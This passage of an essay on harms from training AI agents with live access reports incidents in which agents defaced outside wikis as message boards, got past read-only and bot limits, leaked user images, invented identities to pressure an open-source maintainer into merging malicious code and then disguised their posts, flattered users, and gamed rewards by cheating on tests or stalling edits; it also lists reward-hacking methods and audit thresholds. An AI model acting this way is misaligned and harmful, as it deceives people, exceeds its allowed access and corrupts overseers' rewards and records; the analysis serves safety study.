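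The researchers had no access to OpenAI's records, so they inferred who ran the agents. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, and 98.5% of the suspected edits came from addresses belonging to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Neither fact proves much alone, because anyone can choose an account name and anyone can rent machines from Microsoft. The researchers also found related traffic from the service that fetches web pages for ChatGPT, which is stronger evidence.

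Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the editing stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI came to the site. The researchers concluded that OpenAI staff had probably discovered the agents and shut them down. The timing fits, but the editing would also have stopped if the run had simply finished that day.

On September 5, the day after the first Reuters report, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had turned wiki sites into message boards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026). It classed the episode as misalignment, meaning that the agents had acted against their developers' intentions. A spokesperson told Reuters that the episode had nothing to do with Hugging Face. In the statement, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed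 another incident* reproduces, the company said it had historically treated misalignment largely as a research question and reported it in research publications. It did not say when it learned about the wiki. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki but would not say when.

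Nobody outside OpenAI has established whether the agents were in training or under evaluation, though Nolan describes the tasks as evaluations. The same behaviour did occur in training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes rare cases in which agents in training found ways to collaborate even though they had no tool for communicating with one another. The more severe forms became more frequent during one run. According to OpenAI, an agent first left a note for others on an internal server on May 12, during a training run. This was the day after the first attempt to edit the German wikis.

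The difference matters because an evaluation does not change the model's weights. In training, a rollout that copied the right answer from the wiki would have received full reward, and the update would have reinforced every action in it. If the agent had also posted an answer for others to use, training would have made posting more likely too, even though posting did not help that agent succeed.

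The wiki also partly defeated the purpose of starting agents in a fresh sandbox. Pages on the live web survive a reset, so agents that began with empty filesystems could read what earlier agents had left there. The trainers could reset the sandbox in seconds, but this did not undo the changes to the wiki, which its moderator had to restore.

The wiki case is best described as harm through an allowed channel that was wider than its builders intended. The traffic left through web access that OpenAI had opened on purpose, not through a forgotten connection. But OpenAI had intended that access only for reading, and the agents got past that limit. Assuming perfect containment does not rule out this kind of harm.

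### Other people's servers

After the wiki story became public, volunteers looked for traces of agents elsewhere. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reported the first results on September 9. Reuters journalists Satter and Seetharaman later reported Von Arx's count of 23 previously unreported sites with credible signs of agent activity. "We have no idea how much is out there," she told them. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* cautions that most of the finds were a handful of posts, many lacked independent confirmation, and the volunteers could seldom tell which company had run the agents.

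Much of the harm was what a site's owner would call vandalism if a person had done it. On a wiki that a high-school teacher had built for a chemistry class, agents made close to 30 edits between May and July. OpenAI now calls this "agent spam" and describes it as posts that may alter information on somebody else's site and require cleanup (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens*, 2026). Nolan notes that these agents had permission to use the web, unlike the ones that broke into Hugging Face, so most of this damage again came through an allowed channel.

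Agents can burden a site without posting anything. According to a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University, agents requested a single campus news address tens of thousands of times. The visits also left the agents' queries, along with one person's access key, in a log that anyone could read. Nolan reports no breakdown there, but on July 4 sustained heavy use by agents knocked out an internal OpenAI server from which sandboxes could install software packages. OpenAI had deliberately given the sandboxes access to this server, so an outage of this kind is possible even with perfect containment. The agents had also used the server to reach the internet, which OpenAI had not allowed, and that was a containment failure.

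Training can put a heavy load on a website because many rollouts attempt the same task, and the same task tends to lead to the same pages. Suppose a training run makes 500 million page requests over 30 days and 1% of them go to one small site. The site then receives about two requests a second on average for the whole month. A large company would not notice, but the owner of a small site on rented hosting might have to pay for the extra traffic. A limit on the agents' combined requests to any one site would prevent this, but a limit on each agent would not.

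Some agents also broke the rules of sites they visited. Researchers found that agents had collected access keys carelessly left on public pages and used them to draw data from a crime-statistics service run by the FBI. The data was public, and the researchers said that the agents had only got round the measures that keep automated programs out. *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) reports a similar case at the US Census Bureau, where OpenAI found no improper access to accounts. The agents reached both sites through web access that OpenAI had permitted, as far as anyone has reported, and the restriction they evaded in the FBI case was the site's own. Even a sandbox that perfectly enforces its builder's limits does not ensure that agents will respect limits set by others.

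OpenAI has told dozens of outside organisations about activity of these kinds, and stresses that such a notice does not automatically mean a significant security incident. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still ranks the Hugging Face break-in as the most severe case OpenAI has identified. Individual harms done through permitted access have been much smaller, but a better-sealed sandbox would not prevent them.

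### The 53 images

On September 25 OpenAI disclosed a different kind of harm, in which agents in its research environment had sent training and evaluation data to outside services. Most of the data had nothing to do with users, but in 53 cases the agents had posted user-provided images to image-hosting sites. The links were unlisted, but the images were on public services outside OpenAI's control.

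The images had come from people who uploaded them to ChatGPT. Constantin explains that OpenAI takes such material only from accounts that let it train on their data, and first removes account details, names and contact information. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the remaining data may still contain personal details. A photograph, for example, can still show someone's face. Gulf News' *OpenAI agents leaked 53 ChatGPT-user images onto the internet* reports that the company declined to say whether the images showed real people or when the agents had posted them.

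The safeguard also made the harm harder to repair. According to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026), OpenAI said it could not notify the affected users because its technical approach and privacy policy prevent it from linking the images back to them. The hosting providers have removed most of the images, but that does not delete any copies people had already saved.

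According to OpenAI's disclosure, the transfers happened before its new safeguards were in place, while the agents were using third-party services. The disclosure does not make clear whether the agents were allowed to reach those services or had evaded a restriction. If they were allowed, the sandbox could have worked as configured and still let all 53 images out, but if they had evaded a restriction, better isolation would have kept the images in. In either case, a trainer can avoid the problem by keeping users' data out of any sandbox with a live connection, without changing the network.

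### One request in a million

Any single page request is very unlikely to do harm, and a developer who watched an agent browse for an afternoon would probably see nothing go wrong. Training multiplies the afternoon. An illustrative calculation with invented but plausible numbers shows by how much. Let N be the number of rollouts, k the number of page requests in each, c the share of requests that the builders answer from stored copies, and p the probability that a live request changes something on somebody's site. Then

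expected changes = N × k × (1 − c) × p

With 10 million rollouts, 50 requests in each and no stored copies, the agents make 500 million live requests. If one in a million changes something, the expected number of changes is 500. If stored copies serve 99% of the requests, 5 million remain live and the expected number falls to 5. The last column of the table gives the chance of at least one change, 1 − e^(−expected changes), assuming that changes occur independently.

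| Share served from copies | Live requests | Expected changes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 million | 500 | Practically certain |
| 99% | 5 million | 5 | 99.3% |
| 99.9% | 500,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 99.99% | 50,000 | 0.05 | 5% |

To make it likely that no changes happen at all, a builder needs copies for nearly 99.9% of requests. Ten million rollouts is a realistic total. One unit of DeepSeek's platform usually runs 3 million sandboxes a day, so it would reach that total within four days if each sandbox held one rollout.

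The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the requests that stay live are no more dangerous than the rest. Stored copies work best for popular, static pages, which are also the least likely to change when somebody reads them. An address that no earlier agent has requested, or a page that the server builds on demand, is harder to store and more likely to have some effect. Suppose that all 500 harmful requests are in the 1% that no copy can serve. The stored copies then remove 99% of the traffic but prevent none of the harm, and the rate of harmful requests among those still live rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. The true number of harmful requests that stay live should be between 5 and 500, and a builder can narrow that range only by examining the requests that the stored copies cannot serve.

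The value of p also changes during training. A learning agent repeats what earns reward, so if changing a website helps with a task even occasionally, training makes agents do it more often, and a forecast based on early rollouts will be too low. By contrast, the 2005 accelerator followed links blindly and was no more likely to hit a "delete" link in its second week than in its first. On DseWiki, the rate also rose because agents could find each other's messages, so one successful edit made others more likely. In such a case, the table's assumption of independence would fail badly, with most runs causing no changes and a few causing thousands.

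### Whether training needs the live web

OpenAI had considered this danger five years earlier. In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton, Balaji and colleagues trained a language model to answer questions by searching and reading the web, with live access during both training and use. They observed that a model able to fill in forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer. If the model stumbled on this trick, training would probably reinforce it, even if no human had demonstrated it.

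Nakano and colleagues rated the risk from their own system, WebGPT, as very low, because it could only send search queries and follow existing links, and was not capable enough to gain wider access. But they argued that the burden of proving web access safe should grow as models improve, including during training. The limit to existing links would not have protected the Backpack users, whose "delete" links already existed. It protected the public from WebGPT only because the model was also weak and had no accounts of its own, and the agents of 2026 were much more capable.

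After that summer's incidents, OpenAI took the opposite approach and moved training to its offline environment of stored pages. This raises the question of what live access had contributed.

The need for fresh information is the weakest reason to give an agent live web access during training. An agent can learn to find, compare and check sources using a snapshot of last month's web, although a user who asks about this morning's news needs today's. If the snapshot was collected after the model's original training data ends, it will still contain facts that the model does not know and must look up. The trainer can tell the agent to treat the snapshot's date as the present, and can include outdated pages so that the agent learns to notice them.

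Stored pages also allow better grading. Suppose eight agents must find a figure on a government website, and the site revises the figure after four of them have finished. Two of the early agents report the old figure, which matches the grader's answer, and two of the later ones correctly report the new figure. The grader gives the early pair 1 and the later pair 0. The other four agents fail and also get 0, so the average is 0.25. The update subtracts this average from each score, which gives the later pair −0.25, the same as the agents that failed. With a stored copy, all four would have been graded correct. Stored copies also exclude pages that other agents have written. If the answer is posted on a wiki, the task no longer tests whether an agent can research the question.

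Coverage is a stronger argument for live access. A collection of stored pages contains only what somebody thought to collect or what earlier agents visited. As the agent improves, it follows leads that its predecessors missed, so it requests more pages that are not in the collection. If this happens often, the agent may learn to stick to well-known sources, which is a poor habit for a researcher. Fetching each missing page live at the agent's request would solve this, but it would also send out the unusual requests that the calculation suggests are the most dangerous. It would be safer for the builders to list the missing pages and have a trusted program collect them between runs, after discarding addresses that an agent seems to have made up. The attempt that needed the page would still fail, but later attempts could use it.

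Realism matters most for tasks that involve acting on a website, such as booking a room or correcting a database entry. A stored page cannot respond to a form, so builders need replicas, which are working imitations of a site that agents can change and the platform can reset. OpenAI's offline environment includes such apps and a message board, so an agent that posts spam there affects nobody outside. But each replica takes work to build and maintain, and nobody will build one for every small wiki and council website. An agent that has practised on a few hundred tidy replicas may handle the real web clumsily, and its mistakes will then affect real users. A few weeks of offline training is too short to show how much ability OpenAI's models lose without live browsing.

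For searching and reading, then, stored copies are better on balance. Live access gives the agent a somewhat wider choice of pages, but it puts the owners of those pages at risk, and they gain nothing from the training. The argument for the live web is stronger in final testing, when developers need to know how an agent copes with real sites and can find out with far fewer rollouts. With 10,000 test rollouts instead of 10 million, and the same 50 requests in each, the expected number of changes at one per million requests is 0.5, even without stored copies. Staff can also examine every request in a test that small that tried to write something, and contact the site's owner the same day.

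## Harm to people who take part in training

Restoring a sandbox from a stored copy does not undo an agent's effects on people. If an agent in training persuades someone that their chest pain is harmless, the trainer can later tell them the truth, but by then they may have decided not to see a doctor. People also remember earlier conversations, so small effects can build up in someone who talks to agents all week.

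Users of a product may supply the training reward through their reactions, paid raters score answers, and reviewers read transcripts to see what agents did. Agents with outside access can also affect strangers who do not know about the experiment, such as the volunteer who moderated DseWiki. Even perfect containment does not protect these people from messages sent through channels that the builders opened.

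### Training on users' approval

Many products let people rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a developer can turn these clicks into reward without paying anyone. The clicks show whether a user liked a reply, which is not always the same as whether it helped them.

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that had been trained with such clicks as an additional reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI started to withdraw the update on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

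Before launch, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users seemed to like it in a comparison trial. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The trial was a poor safeguard because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward, so if people approve of flattery, a flattering model does well on both.

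OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including fresher data and changes to memory, had combined to cause the problem by weakening the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought the clicks had probably amplified the shift. An experiment can separate these causes, which a company cannot do by reviewing a single release afterwards.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues ran such an experiment in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). (This is not the Williams who derived the update rule.) They started with a small open model that already had safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. After each round, they trained the model to follow the best-rated conversations and avoid the worst-rated ones. The updated model then talked to the simulated users again.

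The conversations covered four situations. In the first, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and the model learned to encourage them. In the second, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool returned an error they could not see, and the model learned to say the booking had gone through. In the third, users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. In the fourth, the model learned to agree with users' political opinions, however extreme. These habits appeared within a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues also found them in larger models, up to one with 27 billion weights.

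### Aiming at the few

In those first experiments every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour, but real people seeking therapy probably would not all do so. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users open to manipulation, whose descriptions implied they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in this group and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It did the same when the descriptions did not call the users gullible, so other cues were enough.

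A group this small can matter because of how rewards average out. The invented figures below assume that 2% of users like being told that a harmful plan is a good one, and that most others dislike it.

| What the model does | Approval from the 2% | Approval from the 98% | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone honest advice | 20% | 60% | 59.2% |
| Encourages everyone's harmful plans | 90% | 10% | 11.6% |
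| Encourages only the 2% | 90% | 60% | 60.6% |

Encouraging everybody would be disastrous for the developer, and training would quickly make the model stop. Encouraging only the 2% gives the highest average. A developer watching that average would see it rise by 1.4 points and might take this for a modest improvement. But training need not depend on the average. When an update compares several replies to the same vulnerable user, the harmful reply scores clearly higher, however rare such users are.

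Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity missed the problem, as the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse on them than it had before training. Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by making safety examples up to 75% of the training data. This did little to change the behaviour in the therapy setting but improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Having a second model discard harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped lying about the booking and instead learned to talk users out of making one.

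The main objection is that the researchers wrote the simulated users' preferences themselves, so the experiments show what training does if some users reward harm, but not how many real users would. Williams and colleagues concede that the set-up in which users weighed a harmful action was unrealistic, but they argue that a small minority of users who reward harm is plausible, and the 2% result means that a small minority is enough. They did not test the idea on real people, partly because doing so might be unethical. The GPT-4o episode provides some of the missing evidence, since OpenAI found that real users' feedback can favour agreeable replies.

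*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) reports similar targeting of susceptible users and contrasts it with training in which the model cannot see what kind of user it faces. In theory, such a model learns whatever works best on average across all users. Hiding this information would keep the model from singling out the vulnerable minority, but if flattery pleases people on average, the model would flatter everyone to some extent.

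### Learning from a live product

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains models directly on its customers' behaviour. Its Tab model predicts what a programmer will do next and shows a suggestion, which the programmer can accept with one key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

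0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model learns not to make a suggestion when p is lower. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

The method requires reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor sends users a new version and collects the results every two hours or so. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and its users receive the bad suggestions that exploration produces. The harm to each user is tiny, because rejecting a bad suggestion takes a moment and leaves the code unchanged.

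Composer, Cursor's coding agent, can do more damage because it edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and releases a new version as often as every five hours, after automated tests for serious regressions. In a comparison trial, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

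Composer also learned two unwanted strategies. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to avoid bad scores by issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting such commands as failures. The agent also learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky, because it could not be penalised for code it had not written. The share of conversations in which it edited anything began to fall steeply. Staff noticed this in their monitoring and changed the reward.

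Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide in live training than in simulated training, because real users object when an agent wastes their time. They treat each attempt to game the reward as a kind of bug report. This argument works well for faults that users notice quickly, but Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and a security flaw in the code may not surface for months. The booking error in Williams and colleagues' experiment is the extreme case, where a false report of success earned approval because the user had no way to check it.

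Frequent releases also leave less time to catch a mistake. OpenAI took four days to notice the GPT-4o problem and begin withdrawing the update. A company on Cursor's fastest schedule could release 19 versions in that time, each trained on people's reactions to the one before. This is probably an acceptable risk for code suggestions, but a product that people consult about their health or marriage would need much less frequent releases, with checks that do not depend on whether users are pleased.

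### The maintainer who refused

Users of Cursor at least know that they are using an AI product. In July 2026 an AI agent put pressure on somebody who had no connection with the organisation running it. This happened during an evaluation, not a training run. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well agents could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 evaluation runs with seven models.

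In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the task, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. When somebody publicly challenged the agent, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent messages and files to other people to try to get them, or their coding tools, to run its code.

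On July 28, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. They stopped all the runs within an hour. The messages to the maintainer had gone through an allowed channel, so a sandbox with no faults would also have let them out. The agents had not broken out of their sandbox or attacked AISI's own systems.

AISI found no real-world harm, if harm means a compromised project. The maintainer still spent time dealing with people who did not exist, and may now be more suspicious of real strangers who offer help, on whom open-source projects depend. AISI admits that several cases came close to causing harm and that human vigilance prevented it. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI declined requests for interviews, so the details come from AISI itself, which ran the test. AISI says it intends to have METR review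 the incident independently.

Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five, but this is not a reliable rate. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and reused. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the agent believe it could not solve the challenge without going outside the task. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it cannot yet say whether they understood that the people were real.

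If this had happened in training and deceiving the maintainer had solved the challenge, the update would have reinforced the deception. Trainers can't expect strangers to be as careful as this maintainer, and a run of ten million rollouts would bother a great many of them. Agents working on hacking tasks in particular have no good reason to reach the public. AISI now plans to watch its tests as they run and to require staff to justify internet access each time.

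### Raters and reviewers

Raters and reviewers can be harmed by what they read, even though they know they are working on an AI system. Williams and colleagues warned that some examples in their paper might upset readers. Their model had learned to encourage violence and drug abuse, and anyone checking a model like that has to read many such replies. Raters must read a reply before scoring it, so a low score may prevent similar replies later but cannot protect the rater from that one.

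In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American content moderators who said that reviewing disturbing material had damaged their mental health. Moderators see images and videos as well as text, so their work is only loosely comparable to reading agents' transcripts, but agents that browse the web or produce images can expose reviewers to disturbing images and videos too.

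Better monitoring can make reviewers' work more distressing. If one transcript in 100 contains something disturbing, a reviewer who reads 1,000 at random will see about 10 disturbing ones. If a monitor selects the transcripts and 90% of those it flags are disturbing, the reviewer will see about 900. The developer learns far more from each hour of reading, but a company that extends its monitoring to every training run needs to limit the hours each person spends on flagged material.

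Automated graders could take over some of the most distressing review work. Williams and colleagues found that a language model could distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones when the harm was overt, as in the therapy conversations. It did worse on subtle manipulation, such as talking somebody out of a booking. This suggests using automated graders first on graphic or plainly abusive material and having people review the subtle cases, which are usually less distressing to read. Some people would still have to check the automated grades.

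Agents can also mislead raters. An agent usually cannot tailor its answers to a particular rater because it knows nothing about them. But raters who hold long conversations with an agent reveal something about themselves, and Williams and colleagues expect them to face the same kind of targeting as users.

### Replacing people with simulated users

The main remedy is to have language models play the people. Williams and colleagues generated 76,800 opening situations for therapy conversations with simulated users, so no vulnerable person took part. If each situation had involved a different real person and 2% of them had been vulnerable, 1,536 vulnerable people would have talked to a model that was learning to exploit them. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) argues more generally that developers can use simulated users to test rare or risky situations without exposing anyone to an unproven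 system.

Simulated users are useful only to the extent that they behave like real ones, and in some respects they do so poorly. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language models play customers in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks. GPT-4o, one of the simulators, was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% for people. Simulators typically gave all the necessary details at once and complained less when something went wrong. The customer-service agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, so a developer who tested only on simulators would overestimate how well the agent works with people.

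The simulators also represent some people worse than others. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared them with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Among American participants, agents completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Simulated results differed from the real ones by an average of 11.7 points for Standard American English speakers and 20.3 for AAVE speakers. Simulation would therefore be least likely to reveal a problem for the users the agent already served badly.

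These two studies concern testing, but the same weakness affects training. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant against different simulators, then asked 283 people to compare them. An assistant that had practised with a language model told to act as a user beat the untrained version 51% of the time, no detectable improvement. Practice with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages raised this to 58%. The advantage was largest in open-ended work such as creative writing. In mathematics and coding, where answers tend to be right or wrong, a separate benchmark showed no significant difference between the two trained assistants.

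Making simulated users more difficult does not automatically help. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), a study of customer-service agents, found that agents trained with users who left things out lost less performance when users became less forthcoming, but only because they had performed worse with forthcoming users to begin with. When Zhou and colleagues instructed a simulator to behave more like the people in their study, it resembled them less overall.

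The best simulator in Suh and colleagues' experiment learned from real people's conversations with chatbots. Simulated users therefore reduce the need for real people without eliminating it, and the records they learn from raise the same privacy problems as the 53 images that OpenAI's agents posted. Using simulated users also does not settle what the agent is rewarded for. *MIMESIS* (2026), which presents a method for training such simulators, cautions that a higher reward does not guarantee that the learned behaviour benefits users, particularly in persuasion tasks. An agent rewarded for a simulated user's approval can learn to manipulate without interacting with anyone during training, and the harm begins when people use the finished model.

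Simulated users are still the better choice for most training, because an agent makes its clumsiest and most dangerous attempts while it is learning, and simulated users cannot be harmed by them, however many there are. Developers then need a much smaller number of people to find what the simulation missed. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers compare agents broadly with simulators and then have people complete a smaller set of tasks that includes both easy and hard ones. A few hundred informed volunteers can do this, and staff can read every conversation.

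### Consent

Volunteers in a drug trial can be told the drug's known side effects. It is harder to tell volunteers what they are agreeing to when they help train a learning agent, because the trainer doesn't know what the agent will try next. Their consent can still be meaningful if it covers the kinds of risk involved and the limits the trainer will enforce, for example that the agent will not discuss medical decisions and that a person will be watching.

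The main US rules on research with human subjects, known as the Common Rule, require an independent board to review a study. In most cases, they also require researchers to tell participants about foreseeable risks and let them leave at any time. Boards can waive consent for some studies that pose minimal risk. The rules apply mainly to research that the federal government conducts or funds, and they define research as work designed to contribute to general knowledge. A private company that adjusts its own product with its own money will usually fall outside them, even if its users experience much the same thing as the subjects of an experiment.

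That leaves most of the decision to companies. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would sometimes let users opt in to testing a model and giving feedback before launch. This is better than discovering problems after a release to everyone, but people who volunteer to try a new chatbot may not include many of the vulnerable users who matter most. Cursor's staff do not discuss consent in either of their posts. A product's terms may permit the company to use customers' data, but a programmer who accepts them may not realise that the agent's behaviour can change several times a day in response to what customers do.

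Participants can stop talking to the agent, but the updates their reactions produced remain in its weights, mixed with everyone else's. Trainers should tell participants this beforehand, since they cannot offer to undo those updates.

Strangers cannot consent because nobody asks them. AISI rightly worked with GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, to notify the users its agent had contacted, but only after the fact. The only way to protect people outside the experiment in advance is to keep a learning agent from sending them messages.

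## Rewards and records that an agent corrupts during its own run

Even when an agent cannot reach websites or people, its reward and the record of what it did still leave the sandbox. Either can be wrong, so the trainer may update the model on a false reward or keep a false account of the run, even though the sandbox worked as configured.

### Accident, hacking and tampering

It is an accident when an agent deletes a project's tests by mistake and a grader that counts failures gives it a reward of 1. It is also an accident when the grader crashes and the surrounding software records the crash as a pass.

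*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of the damage agents do, reports that a typing error in a task's settings could have silently dropped one of the grader's checks and turned a failure into a pass. None of the 76 checks contained the error, and the software now looks for it.

Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, traced an accident in an evaluation of customer-service agents. The benchmark's grader works out the correct final state of a database by resetting it and running the reference solution, and it does not restore the agent's version afterwards. Chen's own software checked the database after this step, so it checked the reference solution's result instead of the agent's. It recorded 4,194 passes on this check in 4,320 runs. When Chen replayed the agents' actions on a clean database, 2,883 passed. The overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, and a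 different agent ranked first. The benchmark's own software avoids this error because it uses the grader's verdict without reading the database again.

Accidents can also make a reward too low. In one training task described in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026), the final test sends a file in a format that the supplied server rejects, so an agent that follows the instructions exactly receives a reward of 0.

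*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists known forms of reward hacking in coding tasks, including changing or deleting the tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs, and ending the program early with a signal of success. An agent can also look up the answer. Builders usually make these tasks by copying a public project and restoring it to its state just before an old bug was fixed, but the copy may still contain the fix.

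Reward tampering is reward hacking that alters the grader, its inputs or its records. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the function that computes the reward from tampering with the information fed into it. The 2022 survey *Causal Machine Learning* adds a third kind, influencing the people whose feedback trains a reward model. An agent that edits its tests is tampering, but one that writes code to recognise the test inputs is only reward hacking, because it leaves the grader unchanged.

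These cases are harder to tell apart in a log than in theory. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) warns that an agent may open a file out of curiosity, and that a weak model may trigger a planted bug without meaning to. Sometimes the grader is too lenient. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that wrote all seven required tests but put them in a new file when the requirements named an existing one. The agent received credit, which the study attributes to the grader rather than calling it a hack.

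The distinction between an accident and a hack matters for deciding what to repair, but the training update does not depend on it. Once training has rewarded a mistaken deletion often enough, the agent deletes test files regularly, and the accident has become a hack. The agent does not need to see the grader's code for this to happen, because repeated reward is enough, as *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out.

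### How a rare hack takes over

Suppose an agent uses a hack in 1 rollout in 1,000 and the hack always earns 1. Honest work on the same tasks earns 0.2 on average, because most attempts fail. Give the hack a weight of 1 and honest work a weight of 999, and let each update multiply a behaviour's weight by exp(0.5 × reward), a simplified form of Williams's 1992 rule. After n updates

hack weight ÷ honest weight = exp(0.5 × (1 − 0.2) × n) ÷ 999 = exp(0.4n) ÷ 999

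The hack is in the majority once exp(0.4n) exceeds 999. This happens when n exceeds ln(999) ÷ 0.4, or about 17.3, so it takes 18 updates. Subtracting a baseline from the rewards would not change the result, since the subtraction multiplies both weights by the same factor.

| Updates | Share of rollouts that use the hack | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.21 |
| 10 | 5.2% | 0.24 |
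| 15 | 28.8% | 0.43 |
| 18 | 57.3% | 0.66 |
| 25 | 95.7% | 0.97 |

The average reward hardly moves for ten updates and then climbs steeply. A developer who watches only that curve could easily mistake the climb for a breakthrough in learning.

Suppose an audit catches a share c of the hacks and scores them 0. The hack's average reward is then 1 − c, so the audit has to catch at least 80% to bring it down to the 0.2 that honest work earns. Catching half only delays the takeover, from 18 updates to 47. The required share depends on the average reward for honest work. If that is 0.6, catching 40% is enough, but on hard tasks where it is 0.05, the audit has to catch 95%. A trainer can lower the required share by penalizing caught hacks instead of only cancelling their reward. With a reward of −1 for each caught hack, the average is 1 − 2c, and catching 40% is enough in the original example.

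The calculation assumes that every update contains enough rollouts for the hack to appear, which is realistic in large runs. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on models from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes updates that each use 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts per task, or about 25,000 rollouts. A hack that occurs in 1 of every 1,000 rollouts would appear about 25 times in each update.

It also assumes a hack that works the same way on every task, and not every grader error allows one. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained two groups of small coding models on 250 programming tasks. One group earned reward by passing the tasks' original tests, about three per task, which let some wrong programs through. The other had to pass about a hundred stricter tests per task. Over 400 updates, the share of wrongly rewarded answers in the first group did not grow, and on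 new tasks the two groups ended 0.20 percentage points apart. About 48% of the programs counted as wrongly rewarded in the main experiment were actually wrong, and the rest had failed the stricter tests for lesser reasons.

Zhang found that the models wrote the same wrong programs before any training. Each program fitted only its own task and looked like an honest attempt, so training probably had no general trick to reinforce. Zhang limits the finding to models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights.

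*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) summarises work that also found recurring grading errors more dangerous than random ones. Random errors did not stop a model from learning the right behaviour, as long as the grader accepted right answers more often than wrong ones. Errors that recurred in the same form could stall training or make it collapse. The paper also cites an audit in which leading models, given only the task descriptions, could hack 323 of 1,968 command-line tasks, about one in six.

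### Rewarded cheating at OpenAI

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved and found cheating that had earned reward. In one task, an agent had to recreate a hidden software library and could only send it inputs and compare the outputs. The agent found a way to access the library itself and copied it into its submission. The submission earned a positive reward, so training reinforced the copying.

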